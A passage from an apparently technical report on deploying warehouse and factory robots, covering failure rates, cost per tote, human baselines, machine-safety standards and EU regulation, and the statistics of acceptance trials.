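*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) classifies 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot in much this way. The robot pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves, and it succeeded 85.9% of the time. In 9.3% of attempts it failed to insert the item but kept hold of it and could send it back for another try. Something fell to the floor in 3.8%, the robot damaged goods in 0.2%, and 0.8% had other defects, such as an item sticking out of the shelf. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish harmless retries from damaged goods. The classes also affect one another, since more than a quarter of the damage came from items hitting the floor.

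Human observers checked all of those outcomes, although the robot's item tracking already labelled the retries and drops. A site should also have people check every outcome during a trial, because a robot's log records only the failures it can sense.

### Measuring the people who do the job now

Hudson and colleagues compared their robots with people working on the same floor in the same month, because the mix of goods and the fullness of the shelves affect the pace. The people stowed 243 items an hour and the robots 224, or 92% as many. But a worker upstream removes liquids and damaged goods before they reach the robots, and Amazon designed the system for only 80% of the warehouse's items. The study reports no human rate for drops or damage, so it supports a claim of near parity in speed but not in errors.

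A fair comparison between robots and human workers includes the people who support the robots. The upstream worker feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, nearly three times as many as one person. But at the measured drop rate, the three robots would also drop roughly 30 items an hour on the floor, which someone would have to pick up.

Inspection further down the line matters just as much. Suppose a worker gets 1% of totes wrong and an inspector catches nine in ten of those, so 0.1% of totes reach the customer wrong. A robot that gets 0.5% wrong makes half as many errors as the worker, but if the company dismisses the inspector when the robot arrives, five times as many errors reach the customer.

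The baseline also needs enough workers. In May 2026, Figure staged a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between its humanoid and an intern, Aimé Gérard. He won by 12,924 parcels to 12,732, according to Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026), despite having no training and taking the breaks that Californian law requires. He had blisters by the end. The result shows that a humanoid can nearly keep up with one novice on one simple task at its maker's own site, but not how fast a trained sorter works in an ordinary week. A parcel count also doesn't measure quality. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, which covers the livestream before the contest, mentions misjudged grips and dropped bags.

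Watching one person for longer does not solve this. If a site observes $k$ workers for $n$ shifts each, the variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k\,n}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between workers and $\sigma_w$ is the spread between one worker's shifts. Only more workers can shrink the part that comes from differences between people. Say workers differ by about 10 totes an hour and each worker's shifts by about 5. Twenty shifts of one person leave an uncertainty of about 10 totes an hour, while two shifts each from ten people leave about 3.4, for the same amount of observation.

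Measurements should cover full shifts, including breaks and the last hour, when workers are tired. Tools and pay schemes also have to match normal practice. In *Orderverzamelen Mens of Machine*, de Koster (2013) set out to compare order pickers by tool, incentive system and individual, since any of the three might change speed or quality.

### How often people make mistakes and get hurt

Published error rates for warehouse picking disagree. TouchStar, which sells warehouse systems, reports accuracy of 99.3 to 99.5% for people using handheld scanners and 99.7 to 99.97% for those following spoken instructions. Boxic24, another vendor, puts errors at 0.5 to 2% with paper lists and below 0.4% when lights mark the right shelf. Both companies benefit if paper lists look bad. Yet in an older survey reported by SupplyChainBrain, more than half of the companies had a pick rate below 97%.

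Part of the disagreement may come from what each source counts. The consultancy MWPVL says that the industry has no consistent way to measure order accuracy. If a typical order has six lines, a picker who gets 99.5% of lines right will get about 97% of orders right. Comparing a robot's accuracy per pick with a human's accuracy per order will therefore make the robot look better than it should. These figures also count only wrong items or quantities, so they provide no baseline for dropped totes.

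Where no records exist, engineers sometimes turn to human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that a person gets a step wrong. HEART, a method that J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from a table of generic tasks. A routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill has an error probability of 0.02, with a range from 0.007 to 0.045. The analyst then adjusts it for poor conditions:

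$$P = P_0 \prod_i \bigl[(E_i - 1)A_i + 1\bigr]$$

$P_0$ is the value from the table, $E_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply it by, and $A_i$ is the analyst's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the condition applies. Shortage of time has an $E$ of 11. If the analyst sets $A$ at 0.2, the multiplier is 3 and the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06. Two competent analysts can easily choose different values of $A$, and the range in the table is already more than sixfold. The method helps find the steps where people are likely to slip, but a week of counting gives a better baseline.

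Injuries are too rare to count that way. American employers report them per 100 full-time workers, calculated as the number of cases times 200,000, divided by the hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate for private industry at 2.4 in 2023, or 12 per million hours, and the rate for warehouses is usually higher. At the average rate, a team of ten would have about one recorded case every four years, and none in nearly four years out of five. A year without injuries at one site is therefore equally weak evidence about the people and about the robot that replaces them. The baseline has to come from many sites doing similar work. Even then, the official rate mixes strained backs with amputations, covers everything a worker does rather than just moving totes, and leaves out unreported injuries.

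### How much slower the robots are

In January 2026, Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the Chinese humanoid robot maker UBTech, said its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

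Later figures for humanoids in factories are similar. Zhang Hanwen, who runs the sewing-equipment company Aitu, estimated 20 to 30% of human efficiency for its garment-factory prototype in 钱江晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026). City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings, need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15 and a fixed arm as little as 10. The humanoids therefore work at roughly 40% of human speed. BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, said in August that humanoids are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). Most of these numbers come from companies that make or use the robots, but they have little reason to understate them.

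A slow robot can still be worth having if it is cheap enough. To match a person's cost for the same work, a faultless robot can cost at most the person's hourly wage multiplied by the robot's relative speed. If the wage is $20 an hour and the robot works at 30 to 50% of human speed, the limit is $6 to $10 an hour. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports a cost of $10 to $25 an hour for Digit, an Agility Robotics humanoid that carries baskets at a Schaeffler car-parts factory. An entry-level job there pays $20 an hour.

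Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% of human efficiency might suffice because robots take no breaks or holidays. The extra working hours lower the cost per tote for a company that buys its robots, because they spread the purchase price over more totes, but not for a company that rents them by the hour.

### What each tote costs

With failures included, the cost of one tote is

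$$c = \frac{R}{n} + p\,k$$

where $R$ is the robot's hourly cost, $n$ is the number of totes it moves in an hour, $p$ is the share of totes on which it fails, and $k$ is the cost of one failure.

Suppose a person at $20 an hour moves 100 totes, which makes 20 cents each. The robot moves 60. At $15 an hour it costs 25 cents a tote and loses to the person even if it never fails. At $10 an hour it costs 16.7 cents, a saving of 3.3 cents a tote. Each failure takes two minutes of a technician's time, or about 67 cents. The saving is gone when

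$$p = \frac{0.20 - 0.167}{0.67} \approx 5\%$$

That is one tote in 20, or three failures an hour. So the robot that needs a technician to free three loose straps an hour only just pays for itself.

The 5% break-even depends on some generous assumptions. The technician must have useful work to do for the other 54 minutes. If she stands beside the robot all hour, her wage adds 33 cents to every tote, and a human worker is much cheaper. The 60 totes an hour must also be an average that includes the stops. If 60 is the speed between stops, each failure also wastes two minutes of robot time, and the break-even falls to 3.3%. Slow recovery has a larger effect. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* that a failed pick by an early picking arm took about six minutes to resolve when a person had to intervene, because someone had to pause the line. If each failure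 took the technician six minutes, the tote robot would break even at 1.7%.

The sum so far also treats the human worker as faultless. If people fail in the same way at the same cost, the robot may fail as often as they do plus whatever its savings can pay for:

$$p_R \le p_H + \frac{s}{k}$$

with $s$ the saving per tote before failures. The last term is a value for the margin in the parity standard, and it shrinks as failures become more expensive.

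### When one failure stops the line

Suppose the totes feed an assembly line that has to stop whenever the robot does. The two minutes of the technician's time hardly matter any more. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the cost of downtime in car manufacturing at about $2 million an hour, which makes a two-minute stop cost nearly $67,000. This is an analysts' estimate, and most lines lose far less, but the effect on the break-even is enormous at any plausible figure. For the $10 robot, ignoring human failures:

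| One failure means | Cost | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes of a technician's time | $0.67 | 1 in 20 |
| A wrong item sent out (the average in SupplyChainBrain's survey) | $22 | 1 in 660 |
| Two minutes' stop on a line that loses $5,000 an hour | $167 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two minutes' stop on a line that loses $2 million an hour | $67,000 | 1 in 2 million |

One failure in 5,000 is a success rate of 99.98%, which is also cited as an industry requirement. Brett, in *Formic's 99.98% Rule*, attributes the figure to Saman Farid, the founder of the robotics company Formic. Farid argues that no factory would accept an algorithm with 98% accuracy, because at 10,000 operations a day it would make hundreds of mistakes. At 99.98%, it would make two. However, Farid is a supplier describing his customers, and the article quotes no buyer. His company also chooses proven parts over new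 ones, so it gains if buyers believe they need at least 99.98%.

Even so, his arithmetic is sound. At two minutes each, 200 failures take up six hours and 40 minutes of someone's time a day, and two take four minutes. Whether 200 are unacceptable depends on what each one costs. At 67 cents each, they cost about $133 a day, which a cheap enough robot can earn back. If each stops a line for two minutes and the line loses $5,000 an hour, they cost more than $33,000 a day.

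The article also treats a robot that is down 2% of the time as if it failed on 2% of its operations. Over two eight-hour shifts, 2% downtime is about 19 minutes, which could be a single breakdown. A buyer should set separate limits for the number of failures and the length of stops, since a line with ten minutes of stock can absorb many short stops but not a single 19-minute one.

Keeping a few full totes between the robot and the line is often cheaper than buying a better robot. A two-minute jam then uses up two totes and the line keeps running. The failure costs 67 cents again, and the permitted failure rate rises from one in 5,000 back towards one in 20. Retries also lower the cost of failures that the robot can detect. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that a parcel-sorting arm that attempts 550 picks an hour with 95% accuracy still delivers about 520, because parcels are uniform enough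 for another attempt to work.

### Writing down the limits

The limits for the classes of failure that cost money have to fit within one budget, the 3.3 cents that the $10 robot saves per tote. Suppose the owner allows help on 3% of totes, which uses 2 cents of that, and $40 of damage on one tote in 5,000, which uses 0.8 cents. Half a cent is left as profit. If the owner instead set each limit at its own break-even point, the robot could meet both limits and still lose money. Failures that the robot recovers from on its own need no separate limit, as long as it still moves 60 totes an hour and the retries don't damage anything.

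Each line should state the unit, the conditions and the counting method, for example "no more than 3 totes in 100 need a person's help, over full shifts, with the normal mix of totes, counted by an observer". "Testing by repeated trials" covers how many totes are needed to confirm a limit. The one-in-5,000 damage limit will need far more totes than the 3% limit.

The budget excludes injuries because no saving per tote justifies loosening the strict limit on them. Neither the team's history nor a trial of a few weeks will contain enough injuries to measure their rate, so the evidence for meeting that limit has to come mostly from the safety functions.

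## Protecting people near the robot: safety functions, standards and law

The tote robot depends on its safety functions to meet its strict injury limit, and an engineer can check these functions before anyone gets hurt. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. For example, when the technician opens the gate, its switch stops the arm, whatever movement the learned controller is commanding.

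Engineers keep safety functions separate from the task software because safety functions are much easier to check. A gate is open or closed, and an engineer can test both cases in a minute. A learned controller can receive more variations of camera images than anyone could test, and its maker may replace its weights next month. The cell's designer therefore assumes that the controller may send the arm anywhere it can reach, at full speed and at any moment. If people are safe even then, the controller's mistakes may damage totes and waste time, but they won't injure anyone.

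### From a hazard to a required reliability

The procedure starts with a list of the ways the robot could hurt someone, including during jam clearing, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. Part of the list for the tote robot might be:

| Hazard | Protection |
|---|---|
| The arm moves while the technician frees a strap | A gate switch stops the arm and keeps it stopped |
| A colleague restarts the arm while she is inside | The reset button is outside the gate, with a view of the whole cell |
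| A packer reaches in through the conveyor opening | A light curtain, a row of beams, stops the arm when a hand breaks one |
| The gripper loses a tote in mid-swing | Mesh strong enough to stop a flying tote |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address hazards in a set order. They must first try to design the hazard out, for example by making the robot's arm too short to reach the walkway. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings and training cover only the risk that remains. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a supervisor ready to press one can't replace a protective device such as a gate switch.

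The next step is to decide how reliable each function must be. On complex machines, the operator's safety depends on the reliability of the control system, according to *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849* from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Most machine builders use the ISO 13849 standard for this step. They assess whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. These answers determine the required performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). For a serious injury, the level is *c* if exposure is rare and escape is possible, *d* if only one of those is true, and *e* if neither is.

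The technician enters the cell three times an hour for two minutes each time, so she is exposed for a tenth of operating time. Under the standard's guidance, an analyst can call exposure rare only up to about a twentieth of operating time, so the gate switch needs level *d*, or *e* if the arm could trap her against the conveyor. If a better gripper cut the jams to one an hour, exposure would fall to a thirtieth and the required level to *c* or *d*. Better task software can therefore make the safety problem easier, even though it isn't part of the safety function.

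### What performance level d promises

Level *d* means that the function fails dangerously between once in ten million hours and once in a million hours on average. A dangerous failure is one where the function does not act when someone needs it, such as a gate switch that leaves the arm running. The figure applies to the whole chain, so the designer adds up the rates of its parts:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{sensor}} + \lambda_{\text{logic}} + \lambda_{\text{output}}$$

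Suppose the switch contributes 2 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the safety computer 1, and the relays that cut the motor power 3. The total of 6 is within level *d*. A company with 100 such cells, each running 6,000 hours a year, should expect about one dangerous failure every three years. The technician opens each gate every 20 minutes, so she would soon be exposed to a failure that nobody had noticed. For this reason, designs at this level usually check themselves continually and have two independent channels, so that one can still stop the arm if the other fails.

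The rate is calculated from component data and a model of how components fail, since a million hours is 114 years and no maker tests for that long. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft technical report on such models, warns that they assume constant failure rates and that users must check whether this assumption holds. For example, a worn gate switch in its fifteenth year may well fail more often than a new one.

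The level also does not show that the engineer chose the right function. A light curtain can meet level *d* and still be 30 centimetres too close to the arm. A camera with no electronic faults may fail to detect a person in dark clothes against a dark floor. The calculation does not account for this, or for a technician who tapes down the switch out of frustration with repeated jams. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to let users test the safety functions where applicable, and a site should test them with real people in real clothing, at a speed that cannot hurt them.

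### Keeping people at a distance

Where there is no fence, a sensor can stop the robot as someone approaches. The stop must begin early enough for the robot to be still before the person reaches it. The minimum distance is

$$S = v_H\,(t_r + t_b) + v_R\,t_r + d_b + A$$

where $v_H$ is the person's speed, $v_R$ the robot's, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react, $t_b$ the braking time, $d_b$ the distance the robot travels while braking, and $A$ an allowance for errors.

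Machine standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it begins to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. The total is 1.1 metres, to which the designer must add the sensor's error, the error in the robot's position, and the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.

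If the system needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a person instead of 0.1, the required distance grows to almost 1.9 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving for the extra 0.3 seconds. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s, with equally hard braking, would cut the distance to about 0.36 metres before allowances, although a designer should allow more at such close range because a reaching hand is faster than a walking body. Many systems therefore slow the robot in stages as a person comes closer.

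The calculation assumes that the person is walking. The 1.1-metre distance is too short for someone running at 3 m/s, who covers 1.5 metres in the half-second. A heavy load, such as a tote of tinned food, can also lengthen the braking distance, so engineers need to measure that distance with the heaviest load at full speed. If the technician could open a gate and reach the arm before it stops, the Machinery Regulation requires a lock that keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed.

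### Limits on force when contact is allowed

Some robots may touch people if the contact is mild enough. ISO's 2016 specification for such robots, ISO/TS 15066, sets limits for 29 points on the body. The limit for clamping a hand or pressing on the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. This limit doubles for a brief bump from which the person can recoil. The limit for the face is 65 newtons and does not double.

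Pressure has its own limits because a corner can injure with a force that a flat panel would spread harmlessly. If a tote's corner presses on one square centimetre of the breastbone with 140 newtons, it meets the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain begins before injury, so the limits leave some margin. But 100 healthy adults can't represent everyone, and limits for blunt contact don't protect against a blade or a hot tool.

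The limits can be turned into a maximum speed. In a collision, the energy of the moving robot compresses the body like a spring, which gives

$$v \le \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu\,k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ its effective mass and $m_R$ that of the robot with its load. The specification models the chest as 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. For an arm and tote with an effective mass of 20 kilograms, $\mu$ is 13.3 kilograms, and the 280-newton limit for a brief bump allows about 0.5 m/s. An arm that works at 1 m/s behind a fence would have to move at half that speed among people, so a site that removes the fence may pay for it in totes per hour.

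### Overriding a learned controller

An independent monitor can also check each movement the learned controller requests and hand control to something simpler when a movement looks dangerous. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Computer scientists developed the pattern in the 1990s for control systems whose main software was too complex to verify. It needs a backup controller that is simple enough to check, often one that only brakes. In symbols, the robot's action in situation $x$ is

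$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_L(x) & \text{if the next situation would lie in } R \\ \pi_B(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the learned controller, $\pi_B$ is the backup, and $R$ is the set of situations from which the backup can still prevent harm.

A safety monitor must switch the robot to its backup action early enough to prevent the danger. Suppose an arm must not cross a line at the edge of its workspace. The arm moves at 1 m/s, the monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds, and braking takes 0.2 metres. The monitor must trigger the brakes when the arm is 0.3 metres from the line, because the arm can travel 0.1 metres between checks and another 0.2 metres while braking. The same principle applies when a sensor stops the robot because a person is approaching, with braking as the backup action.

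This design is attractive because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. It also suits the Machinery Regulation, which forbids control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" from causing actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. A monitor can enforce the movement space in a few lines of conventional code. The defined task is much harder to enforce, for the same reason it is hard to specify.

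A monitor cannot prevent harm that its sensors don't detect or its rules don't cover. It will not stop the arm for a packer hidden behind a stack of totes, and it will let a pharmacy robot place the wrong medicine if the movement itself is safe. If the monitor is set for a braking distance of 0.2 metres and a heavy tote increases it to 0.3, the arm stops 10 centimetres past the limit. If the monitor shares a camera with the learned controller, one dirty lens can blind both. Some designers use a second neural network to recognise people, which brings back the verification problem the monitor was meant to avoid.

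Overrides by a cautious monitor may stop the arm so often that output collapses, and each stop may bring the technician into the cell. The method also works only if the backup has a safe state to reach.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Unlike an arm on a fixed base, a humanoid needs power to stay upright. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A humanoid has joints and will fall differently, but nobody should stand within reach of the fall, which extends further if the robot is holding a crate.

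A humanoid can topple if its power is cut while it is standing, so its safe stop has to include a movement. The robot might put down its load, crouch until it can't topple, and only then cut the power. This may take several seconds, and a fault in the balance software during that time can make the stop fail. Standing still with the power on is quicker, and the Machinery Regulation permits such an "operational stop" if the control system monitors and maintains it. But under the regulation, a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation. For a humanoid, this probably means a reserve battery, an empty zone around the robot, or both.

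No published ISO standard deals with this hazard in industry. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so experts could still change its requirements. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, so publication before 2028 looks unlikely.

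The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to keep their balance, in workplaces closed to the public. A second part is to cover how companies integrate such robots into a site. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid, although such a robot can topple just as hard. ISO's working draft for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, will not close this gap because it leaves balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

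China published a national framework for humanoid robot standards in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Such a framework organises the standards that committees will write, but does not itself set stopping distances or force limits for a site.

### ISO 10218:2025

The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, conveyors and fences. This distinction matters to buyers because a robot that meets Part 1 can still be installed in a dangerous cell.

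The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates the rules for robots that work close to people, previously separate in ISO/TS 15066, and adds cybersecurity requirements, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A robot supplier writes in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian workplace insurer Inail, explain that the class depends on the most the arm can physically do, ignoring any limits set by software or safety functions. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test of maximum force for the weaker Class I robots.

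The old edition required performance level *d* (PL d) for all safety functions. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machinery compliance, reports that the new edition has largely dropped this rule. An annex to Part 2 now lists the safety functions with a suggested level for each. A buyer should therefore ask for the level of each function and the reasons for it, not only whether the robot "is PL d".

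IBF Solutions also reports that the EU listed the revised standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. However, the listing is under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which expires in January. Anyone ordering a robot for delivery after that should check whether the EU has also listed the standard under the new regulation.

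### The EU Machinery Regulation and learned software

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly briefing written after the EU changed its AI rules this summer still gives this date. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the old directive may remain on sale.

The regulation's strictest procedure requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The requirement applies only to safety functions, so a network that decides when to stop for a person may need this assessment, but a learned controller that only moves totes does not. This is another reason to keep learned controllers separate from safety functions. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that is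 trained once and then frozen.

Industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the independent assessment until at least two years after its official guide had settled the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the delay. The associations are right that manufacturers need to know what the wording means. But the frozen network that decides whether to stop for a packer can fail just as badly as one that keeps learning, so a cautious buyer should want an independent assessment of either.

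The regulation also bars a machine or its operators from changing safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Control systems must make it possible to keep a record of safety-software versions for five years. When software makes safety decisions in a self-evolving machine, they must also make it possible to keep data on those decisions for one year.

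Retraining the task controller can also have legal consequences. If someone other than the manufacturer changes the software in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the new risk calls for extra guards that require changes to the safety controls, the change is a "substantial modification" and whoever made it takes on a manufacturer's duties. This should rarely happen with a cell designed for the worst command its controller could give, because retraining cannot make that command any worse.

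### Where the law requires a human supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation does not require anyone to watch a fixed arm like the tote robot. The arm's safety functions have to work without a person watching. The regulation's ergonomics rules also include a duty to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against any plan to have someone watch an arm all day.

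Where relevant, mobile machines that work autonomously must have a supervisory function, which sends information and alerts to a responsible person at a distance. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The regulation calls this surveillance "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch continuously. The function may allow her only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when she can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. The machine must also protect people without relying on the supervisor, through an enclosed zone, sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both.

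CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European association of farm-machinery makers, describes the supervisor as a "possibility". The words "where relevant" partly support that reading, but the regulation plainly bans a machine that has a supervisory function from running without it. A person who steers a mobile robot remotely seems to be a "driver" rather than a supervisor. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. A company that plans to let its supervisors take over the steering should therefore check the rules for both roles.

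The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on oversight. The European Commission's official online text of the rule, *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the rule allows several levels of supervision and does not require someone to watch every movement.

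Since July 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into the part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, robot makers must follow the Machinery Regulation's existing rules but have no directly binding equivalent of Article 14.

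The Omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a safety component. Software has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for automation or convenience. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, however. There is a good case that it excludes a learned controller for a robot behind a fence, but not the software that keeps a humanoid balanced while it works among packers.

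Article 14 can still apply in a warehouse through software for managing workers. The AI Act treats some of this software as high-risk, including systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and those rules apply from 2 December 2027. If the robots' fleet software also scores the packers, the employer may have to provide human oversight of the scoring before any such duty covers the robots.

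In the United States, the federal workplace regulator OSHA has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties, such as locking out the power before someone reaches into a machine. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor Article 14 sets how many robots one person may supervise or how quickly that person must respond, so the employer has to set both limits and be ready to justify them.

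## Testing by repeated trials

Once the safety functions protect people whatever the controller commands, the owner of the tote robot can let it work, count its failures and compare them with the written limits. A trial covers only a sample of totes, so it gives an estimate of the true failure rate, and a poor robot may look good by chance. A well-planned trial keeps the probability of this below a figure the owner chooses in advance, usually 5%.

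### Rules to fix before the first run

A run is one attempt at the job from a stated starting condition. Before the first run, the team should write down what counts as success, how each run starts, how many runs there will be, and the few acceptable reasons for discarding a run, such as a power cut.

The definition of success can greatly change a robot's measured success rate. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 98 state a success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. A third scored the same runs under two sets of thresholds, and the choice between them could shift the success rate by nearly 20 percentage points.

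Starting conditions matter as much. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested several learned controllers on two simple simulated tasks. The best one succeeded in 95% of runs when objects started within 20 centimetres of their usual place, but in 62.5% when they started within 30 centimetres. A team that always sets the tote down on the same mark will therefore overestimate how often the robot will succeed in the warehouse. It is safer to test with totes drawn at random from the day's normal mix.

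If a trial compares two controllers, their runs should be mixed in random order within the same session, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects both. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, as summarised by Abuelsamen, also recommend laying a picture of an earlier run's starting setup over the live camera view, to put objects back in the same place. They want the scorer to be someone who did not write the criteria and does not know which controller was running.

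Blind scoring is harder when comparing a robot with people, because the scorer can see which is doing the work. One partial solution is to photograph each tote after it stops on the second conveyor and give the scorer only the photographs. The scorer can spot a wrong label or a tilted tote this way, but someone still has to watch for drops and rescues.

The team must also report every run. A robot that fails on one tote in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 totes without a failure, but if its maker films ten batches of 20, there is a 73% chance that at least one batch has no failures. Engineers who change the controller during a trial have to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested different software.

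### What a clean record supports

Suppose the tote robot moves 20 totes without a failure. If it fails on a share $p$ of totes, and one tote's result doesn't affect the next, its chance of moving $n$ totes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes Holiday Robotics' framework for simulating factory work, gives the example of a robot with a 95% success rate, which completes 20 jobs in a row 36% of the time. So 20 totes without a failure don't rule out a 5% failure rate, the point at which the tote robot stops paying for itself.

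To rule out a failure rate $p$ at 95% confidence, the trial must be long enough that a robot with that rate would get through it cleanly no more than one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation on the right, three divided by the number of failure-free runs, is roughly the highest failure rate consistent with the record.

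| Clean runs | Failure rate is below | Time at 60 totes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 299 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 14,978 | 1 in 5,000 | 250 hours |

The 95% means that at most one in 20 robots with a failure rate of $p$ would pass the trial. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being good. A buyer who tests a hundred bad robots should expect a few to pass.

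No number of runs can prove that a robot is perfect, because solving the same inequality for $p$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is greater than zero for every $n$. Handling a million totes without a failure would take nearly two years of non-stop work and still not rule out a failure rate of about one in 330,000.

### Allowing some failures

A trial that permits no failures also rejects many good robots. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the robot really fails once in 2,000 totes, it is twice as good as it needs to be, yet it would get through 2,995 totes cleanly only 22% of the time. The team can plan for this by permitting a few failures in a longer trial. If it permits $c$ failures, the condition becomes

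$$\sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

For a limit of one in 1,000 and one permitted failure, $n$ rises to about 4,740 totes, or 79 hours.

The team has to choose $c$ before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean totes but, if one fails, continues to 4,740 and claims the same confidence. A robot exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the trial again after each further failure raises that probability more.

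The cost calculation for the tote robot gave a limit of three interventions per 100 totes. A run of 99 totes without an intervention would be enough to show that a robot meets this limit, but a robot that needs help on 2% of totes would manage that only 14% of the time. A better plan is to run 1,600 totes, which takes about 27 hours, and allow at most 36 interventions. A robot at the 3% limit then passes less than 5% of the time, and a robot at 2% passes about four times in five. The pass mark of 2.25% is stricter than the limit so that a robot that misses the limit is unlikely to pass by luck.

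Whatever the outcome, the report should give the count and an interval rather than a bare percentage. Abuelsamen uses the Wilson interval, whose ends are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left[\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,\right]$$

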